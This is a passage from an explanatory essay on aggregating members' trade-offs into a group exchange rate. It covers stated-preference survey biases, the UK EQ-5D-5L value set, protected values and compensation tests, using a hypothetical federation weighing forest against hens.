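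Defenders of these surveys reply that the shoppers had also read what share of the bird population the nets would save. That was much less than 1 percent in the smallest version and about 2 percent in the largest. People who thought in percentages saw three small programmes and gave similar answers. This is a fair objection to the bird study, but it also suggests that Ben's rate could depend on whether the delegate describes 4 thousand hens as a number or as a tiny share of all caged hens.

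The order of the questions can matter even more. In 1992 Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported a survey in which Canadians said how much they would pay for better environmental services, how much of that should go to disaster preparedness, and how much of that should go to rescue equipment and trained staff. The median answers were $50, $10 and $1. Another group, asked only about rescue equipment and staff, gave a median of $25. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the satisfaction of supporting a good cause, not for a particular quantity of it. A federation can randomise the order of its questions so that the distortions partly cancel across the group, but each member's rate will still contain an error.

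People also demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In 2014, Tuba Tunçel and James Hammitt combined 338 estimates from 76 studies and found that people demanded, on average, 3.28 times what they would pay. The gap was larger for goods less like the ordinary things people buy for themselves. Standard theory predicts almost no gap when the stakes are small compared with a person's wealth. One common explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size.

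If forest and hens show the same gap, Ben doesn't have one exchange rate. He might demand 7.2 thousand hens to give up a hectare but offer only 2.2 thousand to gain one, and the geometric mean of the two is about 4 thousand. He would refuse to trade at any rate between those two, so he would have a no-deal band of his own, even without the disagreement between members that divides the federation. The studies mostly measured trade-offs against money, so the gap could be smaller when someone swaps one good cause for another.

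People also tend to overstate what they would pay when no money changes hands. In 2005, James Murphy and colleagues compared hypothetical with real payments across 28 studies. The median ratio of hypothetical to real payments was 1.35, and a few studies found far larger gaps. This hypothetical bias distorts an exchange rate less than it distorts a sum of money. If Ben overstates the value of both a hectare and a thousand hens by 35 percent, his rate is still 4. But if he overstates only the value of the hens, perhaps because he finds cruelty more embarrassing to ignore, his rate falls to 2.96.

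### Dubious, hopeless or useful

The dispute over contingent valuation grew out of a lawsuit over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* tanker spill off Alaska. Carson and others surveyed Americans for the state of Alaska and estimated a loss of $2.8 billion to people who mostly would never visit the area. Exxon paid for research on the method's weaknesses, including the bird study. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then asked a panel led by Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to judge the method. In 1993 the panel concluded that careful surveys could be a starting point for courts assessing damages.

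By contrast, the economist Jerry Hausman, in *Contingent Valuation* (2012), would give such surveys no weight in public decisions until researchers solve the method's long-standing problems. Until then, he would leave those decisions to expert trustees or Congress. He thinks many respondents have no stable preferences and invent their answers as they go, and he expects insensitivity to scope to be the hardest problem to solve. He recalls that about 20 years earlier he thought the method dubious, while his co-author Peter Diamond thought it hopeless, and says he now agrees with Diamond.

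Other critics ask whether respondents weigh everything in the question. Leamer and Lustig (2017) use models in *Inferences from stated preference surveys* in which some people may ignore the costs and others the benefits. If Ana looked only at the hens in each option, her answers would suggest that she doesn't care about forest at all.

Haab, Interis and colleagues (2013) reply in *From Hopeless to Curious* that Hausman reviewed the research selectively. They claim only that the debate over the method is still open. Carson's main argument is that policymakers who reject surveys still have to value a wilderness somehow. By 2017 there was enough research for Johnston, Boyle and colleagues to write more comprehensive guidelines than the 1993 panel's, in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*. The guidelines separate practices that the evidence supports from those that are still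 uncertain.

Hausman's criticisms are partly about money, but the federation needs only a ratio. Overstatement partly cancels out in a ratio, but insensitivity to scope doesn't. The delegate can check for it by asking half the members about 1 hectare and the other half about 3. If both halves offer the same amount, the delegate should discard the answers. Choice questions probably reduce the problem, because members see different quantities side by side.

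Telling respondents that their answers will count also seems to help. In 2012 Christian Vossler, Maurice Doyon and Daniel Rondeau compared stated choices with real-payment choices in a field experiment on public projects in Quebec. The two gave matching values among respondents who saw more than a weak chance that their answers would affect policy. The theory behind this result covers yes-or-no votes on one project at a time, where a yes vote only makes the project more likely. The federation's delegate would instead use the answers to calculate a rate, which gives Chloe a reason to exaggerate. Members who believe that their answers count may therefore think harder about them but also have more reason to distort them.

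### How 1,200 people's answers become one set of numbers

Health services have gone further than most groups in turning individual trade-offs into one official rate. They need a rate between length and quality of life because some treatments lengthen life and others improve it. The EQ-5D is a questionnaire on which patients describe their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, so it can describe 3,125 states of health.

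A value set assigns a number to every health state. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states worse than death have negative numbers. Economists multiply the number by the years a patient spends in the state to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), so 10 years at 0.7 count the same as 7 years in full health. NICE, which recommends treatments for the health service in England, uses these numbers to judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. The numbers come from the general public rather than patients, because the public pays for the service and may one day need it.

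*UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023) describes the plan for the study behind the newest UK value set, and *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026) reports the results.

1. Interviewers spoke to 1,200 adults from the four nations of the UK between January and September 2023, 1,102 of them by video. Each participant received £50.
2. After practising, each person valued 10 states by time trade-off. The study covered 102 states. Everyone valued the worst state, and about 100 people valued each of most of the others.
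3. If someone thought a state was worse than death, the interviewer offered 10 years in full health followed by 10 years in the state, or a shorter life in full health. A person who is indifferent at *t* years gives the state a value *v* such that 10 + 10*v* = *t*. Someone who would accept 4 healthy years instead therefore values the state at −0.6. The lowest possible answer, 0 years, gives −1.
4. Participants saw how their answers ranked the 10 states and could point out values they would reconsider. The researchers left those values out.
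5. A statistical model filled in the other 3,023 states. The plan was for a model that starts at 1 and subtracts an amount for each problem, according to its severity.

The researchers also checked the interviewers. They flagged an interview if, for example, the 10 valuations took less than 5 minutes in total or the worst state scored at least 0.5 higher than the person's lowest-valued state. If they flagged 40 percent of an interviewer's interviews, they discarded the data and retrained the interviewer. They took these precautions because, in an earlier study of 996 people in England, the answers had bunched at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and some people had valued worse states above better ones. The researchers behind the English study disputed some of the criticism, but NICE declined to use their value set.

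### Choices that move the result

The researchers' choices affect the result even after careful interviews. *What is the Normative Basis for Selecting the Measure of 'Average' Preferences* (Devlin, Shah and Buckingham, 2017) gives the example of a health state with moderate problems walking, slight problems with self-care, severe problems with usual activities, severe pain and slight anxiety. In a British study, 443 people valued this state, and 37 percent of them answered exactly −1, 0, 0.5 or 1. The table shows three ways of summarising the answers and the exchange rate each implies between living longer and living better.

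| Summary of the answers | Value of the state | Years of cure worth as much as one more year alive in the state |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Median | 0.50 | 1 |
| Most common answer | 1.00 | None, because a cure is worth nothing |

If a year in the state has value v, an extra year of life in it is worth v and a year of cure is worth 1 − v. At the mean value of 0.38, an extra year of life is therefore worth 0.38/0.62 = 0.61 years of cure. Using the median instead raises that figure by about 60 percent, without any change in people's answers. The most common answer was to give up no time to avoid the state.

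Devlin and colleagues argue that no data can settle which summary of members' trade-offs, such as the mean or the median, is right, because the choice is an ethical one. They cite a 1985 study of road safety in which the mean value of preventing one death was £1.43 million and the median £500,000. That study raised the concern that using the mean would let a minority with very high values drag along "an unwilling majority". *Social tariffs and democratic choice* (Schneider, 2021) observes that the value judgments behind value sets have received very little attention. NICE has long relied on means. *Aggregating health state valuations* offers a median version of the older British value set, which came from interviews with more than 3,000 people.

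States worse than death have a large effect on means. In one variant of the time trade-off, a small group of respondents disliked severe states so much that their values approached minus infinity. Limiting values to −1 prevents this but hides how strongly people feel. If 10 people in 100 answer −1 but would have said −3 on a longer scale, the mean is 0.2 too high, while the median is unaffected. The new UK model tries to correct for this by treating an answer of −1 as "−1 or lower". *New methods for modelling EQ-5D-5L value sets* reports that similar corrections had important effects on the English estimates. *Drop Dead* (2020) argues that the scale doesn't need to be anchored at death.

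Leaving out answers can also shift the result. Researchers may want to drop respondents who refuse to trade any time or who contradict themselves, but this removes some members' votes. The new UK study kept inconsistent answers unless participants wanted to reconsider them. This seems fairer, and a federation could do the same by showing members which offers they would accept at their stated rates and letting them revise those rates.

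Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026), in *EQ-5D population norms for England*, show how much the choice of value set matters by scoring the same 7,169 people's questionnaires in several ways. The averages for the whole population were close, at 0.891 with the new UK values and 0.885 with the English ones, but among people who described their health as very bad they were 0.243 and 0.313. The worst possible state scores −0.567 with the UK values and −0.285 with the English ones, so restoring someone from that state to full health for a year gains 1.567 or 1.285 QALYs. A treatment that did this for £30,000 would cost about £19,100 per QALY with the UK values and £23,300 with the English ones.

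*Choice and impact of EQ-5D-5L value set in cost-utility analyses* compares value sets from different countries using data from two multinational trials. The largest and smallest estimates of a treatment's benefit differed by 0.013 in one trial and 0.008 in the other. Both differences were about three times those caused by different ways of filling in missing data.

### Where the UK value set stands now

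Since 27 August 2026, NICE has required the new value set in its standard analyses for adults. For decades it had relied on answers from the early 1990s, converting responses to newer questionnaires to the older scale. NICE argued that the old answers were unlikely to reflect what people now care about. In the new set, anxiety or depression and usual activities count for more than before, and mobility and self-care count for less, according to OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*. Part of the change may come from the new questionnaire and interview method, so it doesn't show how far the public's values have moved.

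The worst state's score has hardly changed, from −0.594 to −0.567, but milder states now score higher and closer together. Cheng and colleagues scored the same questionnaires with both of NICE's methods. The average was 0.833 with the old method and 0.891 with the new one, so the average shortfall from full health is about a third smaller. They caution that this isn't evidence that either scale is more accurate. But it does change the exchange rate, because each extra year of life now counts for more and most improvements in quality of life count for less.

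Lamb (2026), writing for the British pharmaceutical industry's trade body in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, describes the body's study of the update's effect on 71 past appraisals. Treatments that extend life generally became more cost-effective, and treatments that only improve quality of life became less so. The trade body warns that patients could lose access to some medicines. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but OHE, a health economics research organisation, also expects life-extending treatments to do better.

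OHE notes an awkward contrast between the value set and other surveys, in which many people say the health service should put quality before extra time for patients near the end of life. The results can differ without contradicting each other, because the interviewers behind the value set asked people to imagine their own health. A federation faces the same choice between asking Ana what she would give up herself and asking what she thinks the federation should give up.

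### How much error each view can take

The federation is unlikely to measure its members' rates as carefully as the UK study measured values for health. Even the heart-transplant survey, which adapted its questions to each person, produced weights that conflicted with about one answer in five. The next table shows how the group's rate changes if the delegate records one member's rate as half or double its true value. As before, the 0–1 scales are based on 10 hectares and 10 thousand hens at stake.

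| Rule | True rates | Error in Ana's rate | Error in Ben's rate | Error in Chloe's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, with a thousand hens worth the same to all | 7 | 6.83 to 7.33 | 6.33 to 8.33 | 4.33 to 12.33 |
| Sum of utilities on 0–1 scales | 2.95 | 2.24 to 4.07 | 2.36 to 3.48 | 2.70 to 3.11 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 3.17 to 5.04 | 3.17 to 5.04 | 3.17 to 5.04 |
| Median | 4 | 4 | 2 to 8 | 4 |

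Harsanyi's sum is the most sensitive to measurement error, because it depends most on Chloe's rate, which is the hardest to measure. Different weights would help, but only if the federation had chosen them for some other reason. The 0–1 scales are much less sensitive, because Chloe already puts 94 percent of her points on forest and doubling her rate raises this only to 97 percent. Errors in the highest and lowest rates don't affect the median, but any error in Ben's rate changes it by the same amount.

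A larger group can average out random errors, but not errors that all members share. If 100 members' recorded rates are typically off by a factor of 2, in either direction, the geometric mean is typically off by only about 7 percent. But if the delegate asks everyone what they would demand for a hectare, and the usual gap between buying and selling prices applies, all the rates may be 1.8 times too high. Their plain average, geometric mean and median will then be too high by the same factor.

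Making members pay removes hypothetical bias, because the money is real, but the gap between buying and selling prices remains. In the earlier example, the members would together pay €93.64 to save a hectare, so they approved swapping one for 5 thousand hens, which they valued at €113.65. If the delegate asked what they would accept to lose the hectare, and their answers were 3.28 times as high, the total would be €307 and the swap would fail. Someone has to decide whether the federation is giving up a forest it already has or buying one it doesn't. Credits avoid money, and in the American survey they predicted donations better than ordinary ratings did, but the votes still depend on how the ballot describes each cause.

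The delegate could infer a representative agent's rate from past behaviour only if the federation had traded forest for hens before. It may never have done so, just as most people have never bought a wilderness. And if Hausman is right that people invent their answers, it is doubtful whether one rate can represent even a single member, not just the group.

A range of rates handles these errors best, because the delegate can build them into the mandate. Suppose the delegate asks each member what they would demand for a hectare and what they would give to gain one, and the two answers differ by the usual gap. Ana's band then runs from 0.55 to 1.8 thousand hens per hectare, Ben's from 2.2 to 7.2 and Chloe's from 8.8 to 29. A band that protects every member would run from 0.55 to 29, and the delegate would have to refer almost every offer to the members. If the federation instead uses the second-lowest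 lower end and the second-highest upper end, the band runs from 2.2 to 7.2. The delegate would still refer the company's offer of 5 thousand hens, and the members could then judge an actual offer instead of a hypothetical one.

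## Members who refuse to trade a value at any rate

Even a careful survey can't measure a rate for a member who says they have none. Suppose Dana joins the federation and says she will give up no forest for any number of hens. She has made up her mind, whereas a member with a no-deal band of their own may be undecided. *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* describes people like her as unwilling to trade rather than unable to.

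*Protected Values* (Baron and Spranca, 1997) defines protected values as those that resist trade-offs with other values, particularly economic ones. Other researchers call them sacred values, even when religion isn't involved. Baron and Spranca suggest that these values come from rules about actions, so people who hold them object to taking part in a transaction, not just to its results.

### What "never" can mean

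Dana's refusal could mean any of the following.

- Refusal on principle: Dana follows a rule against helping to destroy forest. She may refuse to clear one hectare even to save ten.
- Absolute ranking: Dana wants as much forest as possible and cares about hens only when the forest is the same either way. She would clear one hectare to save ten, but no number of hens makes up for losing any forest, or for a tiny risk of losing some.
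- A very high rate: Dana would take 1.6 million hens for a hectare but doesn't expect anyone to offer them.

The delegate can ask whether she would clear one hectare to save ten, and whether she would accept a one-in-a-million risk to one hectare to free 10,000 hens. If she has a very high rate, she should say yes to both, because the risk is only as bad to her as losing 1.6 hens. If she ranks hectares absolutely above hens, she should say yes to the first and no to the second. If she says no to the first, she probably follows a rule against the act of clearing.

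Researchers disagree about whether people with protected values typically feel a duty to act or a duty not to act. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, cite earlier studies in which people with protected values were less willing than others to destroy one forest to save several. But *Protected Values: No Omission Bias and No Framing Effects* found that people with such values more often felt a duty to act than a duty not to. The delegate should therefore ask each member which duty they feel.

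An absolute ranking breaks the continuity axiom behind Harsanyi's theorem, because Dana would accept no risk to the forest, however small. Giving a hectare infinite utility doesn't help, because any fraction or multiple of infinity is still infinite. Losing one hectare would be as bad as losing a thousand, and a one-in-a-million risk would be as bad as a certain loss. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea.

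### What one refusal does to the group's rate

The table shows the federation's rate in thousands of hens per hectare before and after Dana joins. The scales in the third and fourth rows use 10 hectares and 10 thousand hens, as before.

| Rule | Without Dana | Dana's rate is 1,600 | Dana refuses any rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities, with a thousand hens worth the same to all | 7 | 405 | Infinite |
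| Sum of utilities, with a hectare worth the same to all | 2.29 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| Sum of utilities on 0–1 scales | 2.95 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| Sum of utilities on equal-variance scales | 2.64 | 3.63 | 3.63 |
| Geometric mean | 4 | 17.9 | Infinite |
| Median | 4 | Between 4 and 16 | Between 4 and 16 |
| Unanimous no-deal band | 1 to 16 | 1 to 1,600 | 1 upwards, with no limit |

If the federation measures utility in hens, or takes the geometric mean, Dana alone stops it from ever selling forest. On the 0–1 scales, she puts her one point entirely on forest, but the delegate still accepts the company's 5,000 hens for a hectare. These scales don't distinguish a refusal from a very high rate, and they treat Dana as if she didn't care about hens at all, which may be false.

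With four members, the median depends on how the federation settles a tie. At 5 thousand hens, Ana and Ben want to sell and Chloe and Dana don't. Under a unanimous band, the delegate can never give up forest without asking the members, and if their answer must also be unanimous, the federation can never give it up at all. If the band ends at the second-highest rate instead, its upper end returns to 16.

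If the federation asks what members would pay, even a member who refuses to trade can offer only a finite sum. Suppose Dana can spare €200 and offers all of it to stop the sale of the hectare. The others together value the sale at €20, so under the pivot mechanism she blocks it and pays €20. If the federation instead asked what she would accept to lose the hectare, no sum would be enough.

Two opposed refusals can leave some rules with no answer. Suppose Eli also joins and will give up no hens for any amount of forest. The unanimous band now covers every possible rate, and the geometric mean would multiply zero by infinity. The median is 4 again, because Dana and Eli are at opposite extremes. Baron and Leshner warn that when surveys average people's values, one absolute claim can dominate a decision and opposed absolute claims can make it impossible.

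### Why a better offer can make things worse

People often react with anger to trades in protected values, even though a higher price should make any trade more attractive. *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports five studies of forbidden thoughts, two of them on taboo trade-offs, which put a secular price on something sacred. In one scenario, a hospital administrator decides whether to spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or keep the money for the hospital's other needs. People were outraged that he would weigh the two at all, and they judged him more harshly if he deliberated for a long time, even if he chose to save the boy. They thought better of him for deliberating at length in another version, where he has one liver and two dying boys, which the paper calls a tragic trade-off because sacred values are on both sides.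 People who had considered taboo trade-offs also wanted to reaffirm their values through good deeds, which the paper calls moral cleansing.

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested reactions to taboo trade-offs in a real conflict. They surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom supported Hamas or its smaller ally Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed compromise on the main issues. The researchers classed participants as "moral absolutists" if they rejected any trade-off over an issue, however great the benefit to their people. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and roughly 80 percent of the refugees.

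Each participant read one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. For example, in the basic deal for some settlers, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, absorb no refugees and live beside a Palestinian state. A second version added $1 billion a year from the United States for 100 years. A third version included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. This concession was almost entirely symbolic, since the basic deal already kept refugees out of Israel.

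Money or a similar benefit reduced opposition among people who only had strong preferences, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violent opposition. Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect on absolutists. They roughly halved the odds that a student would report intense anger and disgust, and the odds that a refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. They cut the odds of intense support for violence among settlers by three-quarters.

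These are large effects in people with a lot at stake. But the study measured feelings and support for violence, and someone who is less angry about a deal might still vote against it. The deals were also hypothetical, and participants didn't think the symbolic concessions made peace any more likely to work.

Later studies mostly point the same way. Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which one version of a deal over Iran's nuclear programme included $40 billion for Iran. People who held the programme sacred predicted less support and more anger when the deal included the money. Atran and Axelrod (2008), in *Reframing Sacred Values*, report that Palestinians found it less acceptable to compensate a suicide bomber's family with 100,000 dinars than with 10,000, and much less acceptable with a million. People accepted a small payment for the loss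 of an earner or a home, but a large one implied that the bomber had died for money. The anthropologist Scott Atran worked on most of these studies, so they aren't fully independent evidence.

In *Topology of a Gordian Knot*, Assouline and Trager (2015) described the same settlement in different ways to a representative sample of Palestinians in the West Bank and Gaza. Approval depended strongly on whether the description presented the settlement as a defeat for the Israeli side. Symbolic concessions may therefore work partly because the side making them loses something, and that side may refuse to make them for the same reason.

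Nobody has shown that the same thing happens with trades between hens and woodland. If it does, a company that raises its offer from 20 thousand hens to 50 thousand might make Dana angrier, while a public admission that clearing old woodland was wrong might calm her.

### How firm the refusals are

Baron and Leshner ran seven experiments, with about 50 people in each, to test how much protected values weaken under questioning. They mostly used questionnaires about issues such as cutting down old forests, child labour and fishing that kills dolphins.

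In the first experiment, people said that 57 percent of the actions on a list were unacceptable however great the benefits. When asked to think of benefits that would justify these actions, they could in about half of the cases, but changed their answer in only about a tenth. In a later experiment with a control group, the same request reduced the share of such answers from 48 to 34 percent. Answers that people weren't asked to reconsider barely changed.

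In one experiment, people acted as regulators who could approve a genetically engineered wheat with guaranteed benefits and possible harms, such as a wild plant dying out. Among those who had said that any chance of a particular harm was unacceptable, 43 percent of answers still favoured approval when the risk was one in ten million, compared with 7.5 percent when it was one in ten. In another experiment, people with protected values usually accepted a one-in-ten-million chance of a single harm, such as the clearing of one square mile of old forest. They became less willing to accept the risk as the amount of harm rose, although in principle the amount shouldn't matter to them.

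Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", and suggest that researchers could measure trade-offs at small risks and extrapolate. If Dana would accept a one-in-a-million risk of losing a hectare in return for 2 freed hens, her rate would be 2 million hens per hectare. But she may have treated the risk as zero, a possibility that Baron and Leshner acknowledge. In that case, her answer doesn't show what she would accept for a certain loss. Even if the rate is right, it hardly helps a federation that measures utility in hens, because the group's rate would still be 505 thousand hens per hectare.

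Other researchers have questioned the claim that people with protected values ignore quantities. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways. One method confirmed the earlier finding, but with the other, they were more sensitive to quantity than people without protected values. A delegate who hears "the amount makes no difference" should therefore ask again in another way.

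The evidence on firmness may not conflict with the evidence from the Middle East. Baron and Leshner's participants, mostly students, answered questions about issues that seldom affected their lives, while the settlers and refugees stood to lose homes or claims to them. *Sacred versus Pseudo-Sacred Values* (2017) argues that most research on deference to sacred values comes from low-stakes settings, and that deference must decline as stakes rise because nobody can give unlimited support to every sacred cause. The Middle Eastern studies suggest that deference does not decline in this way for everyone.

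### Protest answers

Economists who run valuation surveys call a refusal to put a price on something a protest answer. Baron and Leshner note that survey designers tend to see these answers as a fault in the method and try to fix it by asking yes-or-no questions about a stated price. But Dana would say no to every price, so the researchers would learn only that her rate is higher than the highest one they tried.

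Analysts often ask a follow-up question about why someone refused, then leave protest answers out of the average. Some count them as zero instead. Both treatments can disregard the objections of the members who care most. Before Dana joined, the members' willingness to pay implied a rate of 4.12 thousand hens per hectare. If Dana protests by writing €0 for a hectare because she thinks forest shouldn't have a price, and gives an honest €10 for a thousand hens, the rate falls to 2.86. Leaving her out keeps it at 4.12. Her refusal doesn't make the federation more reluctant to sell forest in either case.

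A group should therefore report protest answers separately and decide openly what to do about them.

### Four ways to write a refusal into the mandate

The federation could make Dana's refusal a constraint on the mandate. The delegate would rule out any deal that broke it, then choose among the rest by the group's exchange rate. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes a similar model for individuals, called Filtered Maximization. People give outcomes a "duty value", discard any act whose expected duty value is too low, and choose the act with the highest expected value from the rest. Unlike a flat ban, this allows small risks. But if the limit applies to each deal, small risks add up. A delegate who may accept an expected loss of 0.01 hectares per deal could reach an expected loss of two hectares over 200 deals, so the limit should apply to the total.

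A constraint matches what Dana means by "never", and the delegate can follow it easily. But it burdens the other members, since Ana, Ben and Chloe would all gain from a trade at 20 thousand hens for a hectare and the constraint prevents that trade. The constraint is easier to defend if most members accept Dana's principle and if it covers only what that principle is meant to protect, such as 100 hectares of ancient woodland out of 1,000.

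Capping the weight of a refusal keeps Dana from having this much power. The 0–1 scales do this automatically, and it would take ten members like Dana, alongside Ana, Ben and Chloe, to raise the federation's rate above Chloe's 16. The median also limits Dana's influence by counting Dana as just one member with a high rate, although a majority of refusers would stop every sale. Critics can object that a cap turns "never" into a finite rate. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticised cost-benefit analysis in 1993 for ignoring norms that forbid trading higher goods for lower ones. Defenders can reply that a group with a limited budget sets implicit rates between its values whatever it says. That is a good reply to someone who wants every value protected, but not to someone who wants to protect one wood.

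The federation could instead give Dana a veto over a limited area. She can waive a veto, unlike a constraint, so she can respond to an offer that nobody foresaw, such as a deal that saves fifty hectares of ancient woodland by clearing one. But she could use it to bargain, for example by agreeing to waive it if the federation backed her on rivers, and the company would know whom to lobby. Granting one veto also leads to more, since Eli has as good a claim to one over hens.

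The federation could also allow a protected value to be traded only for another protected value or for more of the same one. In one of Baron and Leshner's experiments, people thought of a justification for 33 of 51 actions that they had called unacceptable at any price. In 20 of those cases the justification was in kind, such as sacrificing some species to save more. The questionnaire had asked about such swaps earlier, which may have suggested the idea. When the researchers set two protected programmes against each other in a budget, people thought in 66 percent of cases that it wasn't immoral to cut either one.

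Such a rule fits the evidence on symbolic concessions and tragic trade-offs. It doesn't suit a member with a rule against taking part in any clearing, and few companies have something sacred to offer. These choices are also hard on members. Hanselmann and Tanner, in *Taboos and conflicts in decision making*, found that people felt bad about both taboo and tragic trade-offs but found the taboo ones easier to decide. A company could also exploit the rule by how it describes a trade. Tetlock (2003) reports that people often accept a taboo trade-off when someone redescribes it as tragic or routine. The company could present its 5,000 hens as lives saved, and the delegate would have to judge whether that was fair.

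### Claiming that a value is protected

All these arrangements except the cap reward members for claiming they would never trade. Suppose the company's bids for a hectare are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20 thousand hens, and the delegate sells at 4 thousand or more. Chloe, whose true rate is 16 thousand, gains from bids above that but loses from those between 4 and 16 thousand, so she loses 3.2 points per bid on average. If she could win a constraint by claiming that forest is sacred to her, she would lose nothing. On 0–1 scales, the same claim would only raise the original federation's rate from 2.95 to 3.29, and it would not change the median.

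Baron and Leshner accept that negotiators often make false claims of this kind, but think some are honest. Atran and Axelrod say the same of politicians, who sometimes use sacred values to win votes or discredit rivals. The delegate's two test questions might catch a careless liar, but Chloe could learn the right answers. Checking how members behave isn't a fair test either, because, as Baron and Leshner point out, people who sincerely value endangered species may still buy products that harm them, and may feel guilty when they notice.

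A limit on claims would work better than a test of sincerity. If each member may protect only one value, Chloe has to give up protecting anything else, though a member who sincerely refuses to trade two values loses protection for one of them. In a federation with hundreds of members, even one claim each could leave the delegate with nothing to trade. The federation could require a fifth of the members to support each claim. This would make it harder for Chloe to invent one, but would also leave Dana without protection if nobody else shared her view.

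## Compensating members who lose from an accepted deal

Whatever rate the federation adopts, its delegate will sign some deals that leave a member worse off by that member's own rate. If the rate is 4 thousand hens per hectare, the delegate accepts the egg company's offer of 5 thousand hens for a hectare, and Chloe loses because she needed 16 thousand. Ana and Ben gain, and they could share that gain with her. Economists have disagreed since the 1930s about whether the winners from a decision must compensate the losers or whether it is enough that they could.

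### The Kaldor–Hicks test

In 1939 the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a government that lowered tariffs could tax the people who benefited and compensate those who lost income, as Leibenluft (2026) recounts in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*. The country would be richer and nobody would be worse off. John Hicks made a similar argument the same year. A change passes what economists now call the Kaldor–Hicks test if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off, whether or not they pay anything.

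Whether the company's offer passes depends on the unit used to measure compensation. The euro column uses the sums the members said they would pay.

| | Thousand hens | Hectares | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +4 | +4 | +40 |
| Ben | +1 | +0.25 | +10 |
| Chloe | −11 | −0.69 | −30 |
| Total | −6 | +3.56 | +20 |

Measured in hens, the winners gain 5 and Chloe loses 11, so they couldn't compensate her. They could compensate her if gains and losses are measured in hectares, because they gain 4.25 and she loses 0.69.

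Members can't actually compensate each other in hens or hectares, though. Ana can give Chloe €30, but she can't pay her in hens that all the members share. The first two columns instead show the interpersonal comparisons behind the two plain averages.

*The numeraire matters in cost-benefit analysis* (Brekke, 1997) explains why the unit matters when people share a public good. The less a person values the unit, the more units it takes to express their gain or loss, and the more they count in the total. Chloe therefore counts most in the first column and Ana in the second. Counting in money favours people who value money least. Johansson (1998) replied in *Does the choice of numeraire matter in cost-benefit analysis?* that a properly done analysis gives the same answer in any unit. This is true once someone has fixed the members' weights, but Johansson accepts that the social value of an extra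 euro to each person can't be observed.

Medin, Nyborg and Bateman (1998), in *The Assumption of Equal Marginal Utility of Income*, measured how much the choice of unit matters in practice. They calculated the most that each person could be charged for an environmental project before its total benefit fell to zero, measuring benefit first in money and then in units of the environmental good. The ratio of the two limits is the product of the two plain averages, which was 3.06 for Ana, Ben and Chloe. Brekke had found a ratio of 22 in one survey. Medin and colleagues found that the choice of unit also greatly changed the estimated benefits in seven other surveys.

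*Accounting for the distribution of benefits & costs in benefit-cost analysis* (Hammitt, 2020) shows that the unit can also reverse the choice between two policies. Suppose half of a society's members are poorer and would each give up $50,000 for an extra year of life, while the other half are richer and would each give up $200,000. Either of two health programmes would cost everyone $60,000. Programme A would give each poorer person 2 extra years, and programme B would give each richer person 1 extra year.

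For one person from each group, each programme costs $120,000. A is worth $100,000 to the two of them and B is worth $200,000, so only B's benefit exceeds its cost in dollars. Measured in years of life, the cost is 1.2 years for the poorer person and 0.3 for the richer one, or 1.5 in total, and only A's benefit exceeds that.

### Reversals and cycles

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky noticed that a change and its reversal could both pass the test. Suppose the mining company lets Aston and Brook choose between two packages, and each village would rather have one nurse and one teacher than two nurses or two teachers.

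| | Aston gets | Brook gets |
|---|---|---|
| Package 1 | 2 nurses | 1 teacher |
| Package 2 | 1 nurse | 2 teachers |

Switching from package 1 to package 2 passes, because Brook could give Aston a teacher. Aston would then have one nurse and one teacher, which it prefers to two nurses, and Brook would still have one teacher. Switching back also passes, because Aston could give Brook a nurse. Brook would then have one of each, which it prefers to two teachers, and Aston would still have one nurse.

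Scitovsky proposed accepting a change only if it passes the compensation test and the reverse change fails it. But Gorman (1955) proved in *The Intransitivity of Certain Criteria Used in Welfare Economics* that this stricter test isn't transitive. Suppose the villages could divide each of three packages in three ways. The table gives Aston's score and then Brook's, and the scores can be compared only within one village.

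| Package | Division on offer | Other possible divisions |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2 and 8 | 5 and 4, or 8 and 3 |
| Y | 5 and 5 | 2 and 9, or 8 and 1 |
| Z | 8 and 2 | 2 and 7, or 5 and 6 |

Y beats X under Scitovsky's test. The villages could divide Y as 2 and 9, which is no worse for Aston and better for Brook than X's 2 and 8, while no division of X gives both villages at least 5. In the same way, Z beats Y and X beats Z. A delegate who used the test could switch from X to Y to Z and back to X, and the company could charge a small fee for every switch.

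The cycle occurs only if nobody pays compensation. If Brook actually compensated Aston when they switched to Y, the scores would be 2 and 9, and no division of X or Z would be at least as good for both villages, so the delegate would stop there. Weighting people's gains and losses according to an explicit view of social welfare also avoids cycles. In *The Right Numeraire or the Just Weights?* (2024), Fleurbaey and Hammitt say that this guarantees transitive choices.

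### Whether the winners have to pay

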